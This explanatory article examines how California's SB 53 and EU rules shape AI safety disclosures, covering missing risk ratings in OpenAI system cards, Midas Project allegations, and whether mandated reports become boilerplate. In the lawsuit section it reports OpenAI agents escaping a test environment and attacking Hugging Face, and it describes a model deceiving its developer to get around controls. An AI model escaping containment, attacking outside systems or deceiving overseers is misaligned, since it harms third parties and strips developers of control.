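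OpenAI's new framework doesn't seem to have changed its system cards much. In the framework, OpenAI promised to rate each new model from one to three in all four categories. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the three major releases that followed, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed those models under the older framework instead.

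The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. The Astra card reports tests of misaligned behaviour, which give readers some evidence about loss of control, but it omits the rating, which would commit OpenAI to particular safeguards.

In an earlier dispute, in February, the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported.

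Both disputes arise because California's law holds companies to rules they write themselves. As Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company risks a penalty for breaking a rule only if it has published that rule, which gives companies a reason to promise less or to write promises that are hard to break.

### What a lawsuit revealed

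In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an attack on Hugging Face that July, in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. The state is suing under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law carries a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

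According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators full details, so its account may be incomplete even under subpoena.

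SB 53 would not necessarily have made the other incidents public. Developers have to report an incident only if it is "critical", which generally means that it caused death, injury or a catastrophe. It can also mean that a model deceived its developer to get around controls and so made a catastrophe materially more likely. Even then, the report goes to a state office and is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, that office will publish an annual summary without names.

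### More disclosure or more boilerplate?

The best argument for compulsory documentation is that people usually provide it when they have to. When two language-technology conferences required a limitations section, nearly all authors included one. One developer also told Reuel and colleagues that regulation can prompt tests that companies would otherwise skip.

Critics worry that companies will respond with defensive boilerplate. The ban on misleading statements could encourage this, because specific claims are much easier to disprove than vague ones. If a company writes that its model gave no useful help in 200 tests on weapons, someone may later show that the tests were flawed. A cautious lawyer would prefer "this model may pose risks in some circumstances", which nobody can disprove. Conference authors don't face this problem, because an honest mistake in a limitations section won't lead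 to a lawsuit. Their good record may therefore make compulsory disclosure look better than it would be for companies.

California's SB 53 limits boilerplate somewhat by requiring companies to summarize the results of their risk assessments, and its good-faith exception protects companies that make honest mistakes. But the law doesn't specify how detailed the summary must be, and no official reviews it before publication. The EU is better placed to catch an empty answer because the AI Office can demand the underlying documents and run its own tests, but the public may never see what it finds.

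Under these laws, fewer large companies will probably release a model without a safety report. The laws are less likely to make the reports more specific, because companies still choose most of the tests and thresholds. Rules that set some of these, such as a required comparison with human experts on a weapons test, would leave less room for vague answers.

The effect of SB 53 will be hard to measure. California's legislature noted in the law that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so any improvement should be largest among companies that used to publish little. A researcher could score those companies' system cards from before and after 2026 on both catastrophic risk and social bias. The law covers only catastrophic risk, so if reporting on that improved and reporting on bias didn't, the law would be a plausible cause. Another would be that the models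 have become more dangerous, which gives companies more to report.
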